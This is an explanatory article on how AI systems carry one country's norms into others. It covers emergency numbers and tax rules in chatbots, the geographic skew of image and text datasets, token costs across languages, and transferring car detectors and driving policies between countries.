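# Regional assumptions in AI systems built around one country's norms

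## What a regional assumption is and how it enters an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems steer cars, draw maps, read medical scans, remove social media posts and answer questions in dozens of languages. Most of them learned to do this from examples that came from particular places. A regional assumption is a pattern in a system's outputs that reflects what holds in the country its developers built it for but not in others. Developers seldom write these assumptions down, and they may not notice them until people abroad start using the system. The country whose data and norms shaped a system is its home country, and the country where people use it is the target country. For many of the best-known systems, the home country is the United States or, more loosely, the West, meaning North America and Western Europe.

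Emergency numbers are an everyday example of a regional assumption. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports a case involving a language model, an AI system, such as those used in chatbots, that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, with no country named, the model answered "911". That number reaches the emergency services in the United States and Mexico, but in Spain the number is 112. The right answer depends on the user's location, and the model gave a single number without asking where the user was.

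Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish knowing a local fact from selecting it. A model may give 112 as the emergency number when a question names Spain, but fall back on 911 when it does not. To measure this, they asked 32 models 44 questions that did not name a country, on topics such as the legal drinking age and the end of the tax year. They asked the questions in 12 languages and compared the replies with correct answers for 49 locales. In languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, although it matched the correct local answer only 26% of the time. Often the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one, but in 6.5% of replies the American answer replaced the local one. *LUCid* (2026), a study of how models adapt to individual users, found a similar default. Without information about the user, most replies to location-dependent questions assumed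 a Western setting.

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) sent about 2,000 messages, many of them from mental health crises, to five language models. The replies commonly gave generic or US contact details for help, even though the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. The models received only the message, so they had little indication of the user's location. One of the newer models, gpt-5-nano, still often listed helplines by region, which suggests that the fault is fixable. Such a fix is called localisation, which means changing a system's data, rules, thresholds or instructions to fit a target country. Localisation can be simple. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* describes a chatbot with a separate website for each country that lists local emergency contacts.

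### How developers build and test a system

Training means showing a program many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, a little at a time, until its outputs come close to the examples. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the task is to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on chosen material, which can turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers often add human feedback at this stage by having raters compare two answers to the same question, then adjusting the model towards the kind of answer the raters prefer.

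Before release, developers test the system on examples they held back from training. They may also run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers that anyone can use to compare systems. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes the development population, from which the training and test examples come, from the use population, which encounters the finished product. These populations may differ. A difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it handles in use is called distribution shift, and using a system in another country is likely to cause it.

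### Routes of entry

The most obvious route is through training data. In English web text, a phrase like "income tax" often appears near the names of US agencies and laws, so a model is likely to continue it with American details. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, offer this as one plausible explanation for their results. They wrote 60 short prompts on topics such as taxes, pensions and labour protections, without naming a country, and gave them to seven models in English and in Chinese. When instructed to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts.

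The models from Chinese companies followed the same pattern. Under that instruction, they gave US rules in 81.1% of their English replies, compared with 69.6% for the American models. An assumption's home country can therefore differ from the developer's, and here it matched the language. Wang and Suresh open with a press report of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax guidance that had applied US rules to Canadians, though they did not study harm to users. The underlying problem is that the data covers countries very unequally.

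Regional assumptions are less visible in the categories that developers use as labels. A system that learns to predict something needs a label on every example, and that label is often a proxy for what developers want to measure. Suresh and Guttag mention "pain medication prescribed by doctor" as a proxy for a patient's pain. If doctors in one country prescribe more readily than doctors in another, the same label corresponds to a different amount of pain in each, and a model trained in one country will still reflect its doctors' prescribing habits when used in the other.

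AI systems can also carry assumptions about physical infrastructure. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes how Tanzania's government wanted software to help decide which roads to repair. More than 95% of the country's roadways are partially paved dirt roads. Existing algorithms had learned from smooth American and European roads and fell short, so the government and a group of researchers labelled a set of Tanzanian road data by hand and trained a new model from scratch.

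Regional assumptions in written rules are usually easy to see. OpenAI's help page *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* gives readers in the United States a number to call, 988, and points everyone else to directories of local helplines. None of this is false in any country, but a reader in Kenya has to find a number in a directory before calling, while an American reader can call immediately.

Raters' judgments enter a model through human feedback. If raters in one country find American examples natural and helpful, a model that learns from their preferences will come to favor those examples. Wang and Suresh list this among the possible causes of their result, but concede that an audit of outputs cannot distinguish it from the effects of training data, translation or hidden provider settings. Mor-Lan and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They compared models before and after instruction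 tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, and found that the US default grew in every model family. Tuned models tend to list several answers where untuned models give one, and the extra answer is very often the American one. This evidence links the growth to a stage of development, but it does not show that the raters' nationality caused it, because the researchers did not vary who the raters were.

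Finally, regional assumptions enter through the tests that developers use to approve a system. Anthony and colleagues note that developers choose the benchmarks and decide when a model is ready for the field. A safety test made up of American cases will pass an assistant that tells everybody to call 911. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 crisis conversations written by clinicians and counsellors, counts connecting people to locale-appropriate crisis resources as part of a proper response. Across 25 recent models, a model that fully recognised the crisis still missed at least one resource step the clinicians had asked for in 35.3% of conversations. This figure includes every kind of missed step, not only wrong-country advice, but a benchmark that scored only recognition would not have detected any of them.

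Suresh and Guttag name several of these problems. Representation bias is a shortage of examples from part of the use population, measurement bias is a poor choice of label or feature, and evaluation bias is a test that does not resemble the use population. They add deployment bias, which arises when people use a system in ways its design does not suit. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, uses the same four terms and explicitly counts use in a different context as deployment bias. In practice the routes overlap. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) looks for a preference for American English in the training data, in the step that cuts text into the small units a model processes, and in the model's output.

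### The expected loss in a region

A short formula helps to sort these cases. Suppose a system makes mistakes, and each mistake has a cost. The average cost in region *r* is the expected loss there:

$$R_r(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_r}\left[\,L_r(f(x),\,y)\,\right]$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- *r* is the region, for instance a country.
- *f* is the system, and *x* is an input to it: a question, a scan, a camera image.
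- *f(x)* is what the system puts out for that input, and *y* is the true answer or outcome.
- *P_r* is the distribution of cases in the region, that is, how often each pairing of *x* with *y* comes up there.
- *L_r* is the loss function, which assigns a number to how bad the output *f(x)* is when the truth is *y*.
- The 𝔼 is an average over all the cases, weighted by how often they occur, and *R_r(f)* is the result. Lower is better.

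Suresh and Guttag write the training objective in nearly the same way, but with one loss for everybody and with the training data in place of *P_r*. Making both the loss and the distribution specific to a region lets us ask which of them changes from one region to another.

If only *P_r* differs between the home and target country, the result is a performance gap, where the system pursues the right goal in the target country but achieves it less well. In the Tanzanian case, everyone involved wanted to know which roads were in bad condition, but the software had been trained on too few roads like them. The emergency number is also an example of a performance gap. In both Spain and the United States, a good answer connects the caller to help, but a different *y* goes with the same *x*.

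If *L_r* differs, there is a target mismatch, meaning that the goal or rule the system follows is itself wrong for the target country. Anthony and colleagues raise the case of a model that predicts whether a patient has tuberculosis, where someone must decide whether it is worse to miss a case or to alarm a healthy person. In an invented example, the model gives a patient a 15% chance of having the disease, and this estimate is exactly right in both countries. The home country counts a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Not flagging the patient then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, and flagging has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the system should flag the patient. In the target country, follow-up tests are scarce, and doctors count a missed case as only four times as bad as a false alarm. Not flagging now has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, and flagging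 still has an expected loss of 0.85, so the system should not flag the same patient.

### What more data can fix

More data from the target country can close a performance gap, because training lowers the average loss over the examples developers supply, and that average approaches *R_r* as the examples come to resemble *P_r*. This works only if the input contains whatever separates the countries. In the emergency number example, ten million more Spanish sentences will not reveal whether a user is in Madrid or Mexico City, so the system has to ask or get the location some other way. The old default can persist even when the location is given. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their test with the locale stated in the prompt and found that, among the more accurate models, the better a model did overall, the larger the share of its remaining errors that were American answers.

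In the tuberculosis example, more scans would sharpen the estimate of 15%, but they would not help decide whether a miss is four or nine times as bad as a false alarm. Suresh and Guttag make a related point with a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more images of women. The other has a program that rates job candidates and marks women down. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old. He needs a different label, since more data with the old one only trains the program to match the prejudiced ratings more precisely.

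Data can still inform the choice of *L_r*. Researchers can survey doctors or patients about how they weigh a miss against a false alarm. But people in one country will give different answers, so someone has to decide whose answers count and how to combine them. That decision is disputed, and surveying more people does not settle it.

The two problems are also hard to tell apart when *y* is itself a judgment. If local raters label a social media post "offensive", the label reflects a local norm, though it looks like a fact about *P_r*. A developer who retrains on labels from the target country may believe they have closed a performance gap when they have in fact adopted a new target.

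### Regions inside countries

In the formula, *r* does not have to be a country. In Suresh and Guttag's example, training data that represents the population of Boston may not represent that of Indianapolis. Minimum wages also vary between US states. Anthony and colleagues stress that many of the harms they describe in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia may also be common among marginalised communities in Europe and North America.

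Variation within a country can exceed variation between countries, and national averages hide it. For example, a system might have an error rate of 10% in one country and 12% in another. If two thirds of the cases in the first country come from cities, where the rate is 4%, and one third from the countryside, where it is 22%, the average is 10%. The gap within that country is 18 points, nine times the gap between the two national averages. Data often exist at the country level, and laws and emergency numbers mostly follow national borders, but road surfaces, dialects and moral views follow them much less closely.

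### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have studied regional assumptions with several methods, which answer different questions. Counting data can show where a system's examples came from, but not how the system behaves. In a transfer experiment, researchers train a model on one country's data and test it on another's. In the strictest version, zero-shot transfer, the model gets no further training on data from the new country. Transfer experiments measure performance gaps well, but they usually score both countries by the same rule, so they do not reveal a target mismatch.

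Field tests run the finished system on real roads or in real clinics and reveal problems that no dataset contained. They rarely isolate the cause, because so many things differ between two places. Case reviews examine individual decisions and can explain in detail how an error happened, but reviewers tend to start from disputed cases, so the error rates they find do not apply to undisputed ones. Surveys record what people want or what they say has happened to them, so they are the most direct evidence about *L_r*. Deciding whether a system ought to follow the majority in such a survey requires normative argument (reasoning about what people ought to do). Its conclusions depend on premises about fairness and authority that none of the other methods can test.

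## Counts of where training images and text come from

Counting is the simplest way to look for a regional assumption, because it needs only the training data and a way to tell which country each item came from. But web photographs rarely carry a reliable location, and many companies keep their training data private, so researchers have worked from whatever evidence they could find.

### Photographs

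Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined ImageNet and Open Images in *No Classification without Representation*. Developers used these two public collections to train image classifiers, programs that pick a label for a picture. The researchers used web addresses and surrounding text to assign a country to about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, and to a smaller share of ImageNet's 14 million. The United States supplied 32% of the images they could place in Open Images and about 45% of those in ImageNet. China and India, then the two most populous countries, supplied roughly 1% and 2% of each collection.

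To test the effect of the imbalance, the researchers asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of people such as bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. A second classifier, trained on Open Images, recognised American and Australian grooms with confidence but was much less consistent on grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. For some other labels, the scores barely differed between countries. The test may understate the problem, because the search tools used to find the pictures relied partly on image classifiers, so the pictures hardest to classify were less likely to turn up.

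In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of household objects. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a dataset that covers 264 homes in 54 countries and records each household's income. Each system gave five guesses per photograph, and human annotators judged whether any was right. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso.

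Shown a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home, object-recognition systems guessed cheese, bread and other foods. For soap in a British home, they guessed sinks, taps and, in one case, a soap dispenser. The word "soap" describes a function, so it covers both an unwrapped block on a dish and liquid in a pump bottle. "Stove" likewise covers a gas hob set into a worktop and a clay hearth with a wood fire under the pot. A classifier learns from an object's appearance and surroundings, so if most of its examples of soap sit beside a tap, the tap becomes part of the evidence for soap. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) breaks these differences down by object. Kitchen sinks in poor and rich homes differed most in shape, pose and background, while nappies differed most in colour, shape and texture.

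DeVries and colleagues point to a second cause besides the shortage of pictures from some countries. Collectors usually start from a list of English words and search for images that people have tagged with them. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns visibly different pictures from searching in English, so collectors who work only in English miss them. Some of the Dollar Street labels are also debatable. In a poorer home, "refrigerator" may refer to pots that keep things cool, so "pot" is not clearly a wrong answer.

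The collections have since grown enormously, but they are still lopsided. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied three sets of captioned web images that developers use to train current image models. They took captions containing any of 20 common words, such as "house" or "road", and used a language model to extract the place names and match them to countries using a geographical database. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could match to a country, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) but only weakly with its population.

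Those figures are for English captions. In the Spanish captions of one set, South America's share rose to 26.4%, so part of the skew comes from the choice of language. The figures also leave out the 55% to 58% of English captions that name no place. Among captions about kitchens, more than 80% name none. People may mention a country mainly when travelling or selling something, so the images with a known location may be a poor guide to the rest.

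### Tests with the same number of images per country

*Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that take in both images and text, asking them to name the country shown in each of 100 photographs from each of 211 countries. Averaged across the models, accuracy was 49.1% for South Asia, 41.9% for North America and 30.9% for Western Europe, but 11.8% for Central Africa and 11.1% for Central America. When the models chose between the correct country and four others picked at random, accuracy rose to 68.2% for Central Africa and 85.5% for South Asia.

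South Asia's lead means the bias is not simply Western, but the lead partly reflects how the models guess. They answered "USA", "India" and "Brazil" far too often and placed many African photographs in India. A model that defaults to "India" when uncertain will get most Indian photographs right even if it is not especially good at identifying Indian scenes. Naming the country is also a different skill from recognising what is in the picture, so these results do not directly update the household-object study.

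The benchmark *TimeSpot* (2026) has an uneven number of photographs per country, and accuracy was higher for countries with more of them. This may be because countries with many photographs in the test also have many in the training data. That explanation is more likely than the paper's, which is that larger samples have less statistical noise, because noise makes an average less certain without making it lower. *NormViz* (2026), another benchmark, tests 21 models on images of social norms from 16 countries and counts how many models score below their own average on each country. This separates countries that are hard for most models from countries where a few weak models lower the mean.

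### Languages and the price of a token

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank concludes that AI models are often less accurate in these languages, though its article counts web addresses and does not test any model.

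The imbalance affects how text is divided up for a language model, and this effect can be measured exactly. Before the model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. Developers commonly build the list by starting with single characters or bytes, adding the pair that occurs side by side most often in a large sample of text, and repeating until the list is full. Because English dominates the sample, common English words become single tokens, while a word in a rare script may be split into individual bytes.

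Companies charge by the token, and the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is also measured in tokens. Researchers therefore compare the number of tokens that the same text needs in two languages:

$$P(\ell) = \frac{N(\ell)}{N(\text{en})}$$

Here *N(ℓ)* is the number of tokens for a text in language *ℓ*, and *N*(en) is the number for the same text in English. Câmara (2026) explains in *Inherited Weights* that a premium of 2 means paying twice as much and using twice as much of the context window.

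*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured this premium on about 2,000 translated sentences. The table gives some of its results for two OpenAI tokenizers and one from Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and later | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
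| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

They also estimate that an imaginary customer service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 102,800 in Marathi and 283,600 in Odia. The estimate covers only the conversation text and assumes that the bot replies in the customer's language. Adding a fixed block of English instructions would shrink the relative gap, because it would cost the same in every language. Prices differ more between models than between most languages. In English, GPT-4o costs 16 times as much as Sarvam's larger model.

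African languages show a similar range. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) found that the tokenizer OpenAI uses for GPT-5 produces more tokens per word than it does for English, with a median ratio of 1.88 across 19 languages, 1.35 for Hausa and 7.36 for Amharic. A context window that holds about 105,000 English words holds about 14,000 Amharic ones. Counting tokens per word instead of per text exaggerates the difference for languages that pack more meaning into each word, such as Zulu. By the same measure, however, the ratio for Amharic is only 2.47 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, so much of the difference for Amharic depends on which pieces a developer includes in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

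### What language models know about places

*Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) proposes four indicators for finding regions that a model represents poorly. The first counts how many of the world's 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants appear as whole words in a model's token list. The list for BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, included 33.8% of these cities in North America and 5.0% in Africa. The indicator fails for newer models that generate text, because their lists consist mainly of word fragments. The few cities on those lists tend to be spelled like ordinary words, such as Bath.

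The second indicator measures how often a model correctly names the country a city is in. BERT was right for 37% of European cities and 19% of African ones. GPT-3.5 was right for 71% of European cities and 81% of African ones, and Llama 3 scored about 71% on both. These results support Decoupes and colleagues' conclusion that language models contain less knowledge about Africa than about any other continent much better for BERT than for the later models. Shared names complicate the scores, since models tend to place an American Paris or Athens in Europe.

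The other two indicators concern distance. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and two words that it treats as similar have lists that point in similar directions. The third indicator checks whether cities that are close on the map are also close in this sense. The match was weak everywhere, though for BERT it was better in Europe than in Africa. The fourth combines the two distances in an index:

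$$\text{GDI} = \frac{1 + D_{\text{sem}}}{1 + D_{\text{geo}}}$$

*D*<sub>sem</sub> is the distance between two cities inside the model, and *D*<sub>geo</sub> is their distance on the map, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means the cities are further apart in the model than on the map. Oceania was unusually close to the rest of the world in the model, while Europe (especially eastern Europe) and Africa were unusually far from it.

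This last result needs caution because, if the distances inside a model hardly vary, the index will be low for any place that is remote on the map, whatever the training text contained. Oceania's average is about four fifths of Europe's in all eight models for which the researchers give figures. Such a steady ratio across very different models suggests that the index mostly reflects geography. The uncorrected distances are more informative. In BERT, the countries furthest from the world's largest cities include Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mauritania.

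### Patients and researchers

The same imbalance exists inside countries. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) describes a review of five years of studies that trained diagnostic algorithms. Among the US studies whose patients the reviewers could locate, 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients. The sample was small, at 56 studies according to *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2021). That paper tested a tool for finding bleeding in the brain on scans from 44 states, which shows that wider coverage is possible.

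*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) counted the patient groups in studies of medical AI already in clinical use. Of these groups, 28.7% came from China, 18.9% from the United States, and none from low-income countries. Within China and the United States, the patients came mostly from affluent areas.

Researchers who look for such problems are also geographically concentrated. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) examined 692 papers on AI bias and found that 48.7% had a first author based in the United States. The figure was 58.3% for work on general definitions and methods, which specialists in medicine or language then borrow. The databases they searched mainly index English-language work, so the true imbalance may be smaller. They also acknowledge that their data do not show that methods from a few countries work less well elsewhere.

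### From a low share to a worse result

There is a simple reason to expect a low share to hurt. In the average loss that training lowers, each region counts in proportion to its share:

$$\sum_r w_r\,R_r(f)$$

*R_r(f)* is the expected loss in region *r*, as before, and *w_r* is the region's share of the training data. With ImageNet's shares, classifying ten more of every hundred American images correctly raises overall accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while the same improvement on Chinese images raises it by 0.1 points. When a model cannot improve on both, training will favour the American images.

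Often it can do both, because much of what a model learns in one place works in another. This is presumably why some of Shankar and colleagues' labels scored about the same everywhere. Scale also helps, since 1% of a billion images is ten million, not far short of all of ImageNet. GPT-3.5's good results on African cities fit this explanation, though nobody outside OpenAI can check how much African text it learned from.

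Labelled examples from the target country can also make up for that country's low share of the original training data. Decoupes and colleagues looked at published results for classifiers that sort English-language tweets about 19 disasters by their use to relief workers. The classifiers had been trained on labelled tweets about the same disasters. They did very well on earthquakes in Ecuador and Mexico and worst on hurricanes that hit the United States, so the type of disaster seemed to matter more than the country. The comparison is imperfect because tweets about the American hurricanes named streets and neighbourhoods, while those from Ecuador mostly named only the country.

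Token counts also predict accuracy poorly. Somide compared the premiums of 15 African languages with GPT-4o's scores on three tests and found almost no correlation (0.04). Amharic averaged 59% with a premium of 7.36, while Wolof averaged 37% with a premium of 1.52. Somide argues that accuracy depends on how much text in a language the model was trained on, whereas the premium depends largely on the language's script. That is plausible, but 15 languages are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, and only one of them uses a non-Latin script.

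Whether a country is under-represented also depends on what its count is compared with. India's 2% of ImageNet looks small relative to its population, but a landlocked country with few pictures of beaches is not under-represented. Basu and colleagues compared the captions for eight kinds of object with estimates of where those objects are. On average, about a third of countries had less than two thirds of the share those estimates implied.

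A country's images may be very similar even when it has a fair share of them. In the largest set Basu and colleagues studied, Norway has more images than Mexico, but Norway's are less varied and mostly show mountains, bridges and views. A model's output can also be less varied than the data. When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on such captions, for cars in India, it generated old and dilapidated ones, although the real photographs showed many kinds.

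Missing data can also do harm that no accuracy test would detect, because it affects which tools people build. Amit Kaushal, a doctor who worked on the Stanford review, pointed out that a researcher with data from only three states can build algorithms for patients there. Health problems more common elsewhere, Kaushal said, "won't even be on my radar".

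## Experiments that move driving models to another country

Counting training data shows where a model is likely to do badly, but not how badly. For driving, researchers can measure the drop in performance with transfer experiments, because companies and universities have published recordings of traffic from several countries. The models they test include detectors, which find other vehicles, and policies, which decide how the car should move.

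### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car using data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams and returns a cloud of points. They trained a detector on each of five datasets and tested it on all five. One dataset, KITTI, came from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany, three came from US cities, and one came from Boston and Singapore.

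The detector trained on KITTI did very badly on data that the self-driving company Waymo had recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On the easiest cases it scored 11.9 out of 100, while a detector trained on Waymo's own data scored 85.3. (The score, average precision, rises when a detector finds more of the real cars and falls when it raises false alarms.) The Waymo-trained detector did about as badly on KITTI's German roads, where it scored 13.1 and the KITTI-trained detector scored 82.5.

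These scores depend on a pass mark. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box by more than 0.7, where overlap means

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{volume inside both boxes}}{\text{volume inside at least one of them}}$$

On the German data, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the local one once the required overlap between predicted and true boxes was lowered to 0.4. They had been finding the cars but drawing boxes that did not fit them.

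The average car is 3.89 metres long and 1.62 metres wide in KITTI, and 4.80 metres long and 2.11 metres wide in Waymo's data. A detector that has learned German sizes will tend to draw a box about a fifth too short and a quarter too narrow for an American car. If the box's centre and angle are exactly right, it lies entirely inside the true box, so the overlap seen from above is the ratio of their areas, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. This is already below the 0.7 threshold, and the difference in height lowers the overlap in three dimensions to about 0.5. The detector cannot easily avoid this error, because lidar reaches only the near side of a car and the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars it learned on.

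To check that size was the cause, Wang, Chen and colleagues corrected the size of the box around each car the German detector had found, without changing the box's position or angle. The score on Waymo's data rose from 11.9 to 77.1. This somewhat overstates the role of size, since a local detector also has to estimate sizes. On one of the other US datasets, the German detector scored 65.7 with the correct sizes, while the detector trained on that dataset scored 57.8.

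In practice nobody knows the true size of each car in advance, so the researchers designed a correction that needs only averages:

1. Subtract the average car size in the German data from the average in the American data. For Waymo, the difference is 0.91 metres in length, 0.49 in width and 0.26 in height.
2. Add this difference to the box around every labelled car in the German training scenes.
3. Stretch the lidar points inside each old box to fill the new one, and paste them back into the scene.
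4. Fine-tune the detector on the altered scenes.

The table compares this correction with some alternatives. The overhead score ignores height.

| Detector tested on Waymo's data (easy cases) | Overhead score | 3D score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Germany, unchanged | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Same, with the size difference added to its predictions | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Same, fine-tuned on resized German cars | 84.6 | 53.3 |
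| Same, fine-tuned on ten labelled US scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |
| Trained on Waymo's data | 90.1 | 85.3 |

Adding the size difference to the predictions works for boxes viewed from above but hardly helps in three dimensions, and it made results worse on some datasets. The detector already draws slightly larger boxes for larger cars, so adding the full difference can overshoot. Resizing the cars in the training data avoids much of this problem and needs no labelled American data. Using ten labelled American scenes worked even better than resizing based on average car sizes.

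Some of the size difference may come from the labels rather than the cars themselves. The researchers also collected car sales figures, in which the average American car is 0.75 metres longer than the average German one but only 0.14 metres wider. With those sizes, the overlap would be about 0.79 from above, which passes, and about 0.67 in three dimensions, which narrowly fails. Waymo's labels also put every kind of vehicle in the "car" category, while KITTI has a separate one for trucks. A detector moved from Germany to the United States is therefore tested on bigger cars and with a broader definition of a car. The correction still brought notable improvements when it used the sales figures.

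Car size matters less between other pairs of places. Eskandar studied the problem again in 2024 with newer detectors, in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*. Many of these detectors start with a standard box, called an anchor, and adjust it to fit the points. Changing the anchor's size at test time raised one Waymo-trained detector's score from 16.4 to 66.8 on German data, but only from 18.7 to 21.3 on data from Boston and Singapore. Cars in the Boston and Singapore data are nearly as large as Waymo's, and the lidar has half as many beams, so most of the remaining loss must have causes other than car size. Eskandar chose the anchors using labelled data from the target location, so these gains also depended on local labels. Randomly resizing cars during training needs no such labels. It raised the German score to 41.9, but lowered the Boston and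 Singapore score to 14.1 and the score on Waymo's own data from 57.4 to 49.0.

### Adapting a policy with a map of the new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving policy to a new city using the city's map and a few general facts about its traffic.

The experiment began with a policy that had learned to imitate drivers in Boston by predicting what they did next in 3,200 recorded scenes, each nine seconds long. The researchers then built a simulator of Singapore. A program generated 25,600 scenes by placing cars on the Singapore map at plausible speeds and densities and giving each one a destination further along its route. One policy controlled all the moving cars, which is called self-play. It improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and shifts towards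 those that earn more reward. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 each for colliding and for leaving the road.

These rewards would allow a car to swerve or brake in ways that no person would, as long as it arrived. NOMAD therefore adds a penalty for abandoning the habits learned from Boston's drivers. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^0(\cdot\,|\,o_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,o_t)\big)\right]$$

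- *J*<sub>PPO</sub> is the usual objective of the reinforcement learning method, which favours actions that earn more reward than expected.
- *π*<sup>0</sup> is the original Boston policy and *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the policy being adapted. Each gives a probability to every possible action.
- *o<sub>t</sub>* is what the car observes at step *t*, and *H* is the number of steps in a scene.
- *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and *λ*, set at 0.08, determines how much that distance counts.

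To illustrate the penalty with an invented example, suppose the Boston policy is equally likely to steer left or right around an obstacle. If the adapted policy keeps the 50–50 split, *D*<sub>KL</sub> is 0. At 90–10 it is 0.51, at 99–1 it is 1.61, and at 100–0 it is infinite. The policy can therefore make rare a habit that causes problems in the new city, but the penalty strongly discourages dropping it altogether. A policy trained from scratch in the Singapore simulator, with no Boston habits to preserve, reached its destinations almost every time but moved less like a human driver.

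Before adaptation, the Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore test scenes. After adaptation, it did so in 87% to 94%, depending on which saved version of the policy the researchers tested. A realism score, which compares the cars' movements with those of recorded Singapore drivers, rose from 0.68 to about 0.76; replayed human driving scored 0.81. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. In one comparison, the share of scenes in which the car failed after leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

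The Boston policy was weak even at home, so the rise from 42% to over 90% overstates the damage done by moving it to another country. It succeeded in 55.8% of scenes in Boston, and a policy that imitated Singapore's own drivers succeeded in 55.5% of scenes in Singapore. The Boston policy lost about 13 points in the move, whereas NOMAD added at least 45, so much of the gain must be general improvement from extensive practice. To test whether the local map also mattered, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues gave the Boston policy the same kind of practice on Boston's map and then tested it in Singapore. It improved, but far less than the policy that had practised on Singapore's map, so the local map did contribute to the gain.

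### Left-hand and right-hand traffic

The researchers also tried the reverse move, from Singapore, where cars drive on the left, to Boston, where they drive on the right. In one simulated scene, a policy trained in Singapore kept to the left. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four cars had collided, two had left the road and none had reached its destination. After adaptation with NOMAD, all four kept right and reached their destinations.

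Driving side causes some striking failures but accounts for little of the overall loss. When the researchers mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic ran on the right, the Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%, recovering about an eighth of the 13 points lost in the move. Mirroring the Boston map raised the Singapore policy's success rate by a similar amount, from 36.7% to 38.2%. NOMAD's gains were also about as large between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both have right-hand traffic. Lane widths, junction layouts and traffic density also differ between cities, and in some scenes cars trained in Boston drifted off Singapore's narrower roads.

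A later experiment found almost no loss. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a July study from the company Applied Intuition, trained policies entirely by self-play, with no human driving to imitate. One policy practised only on maps of US cities, where traffic keeps right. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it scored 0.747 for realism, while a policy whose practice maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Singapore was also among the highest-scoring places in a separate safety test. The US policy had apparently learned to follow its lane rather than simply keep right.

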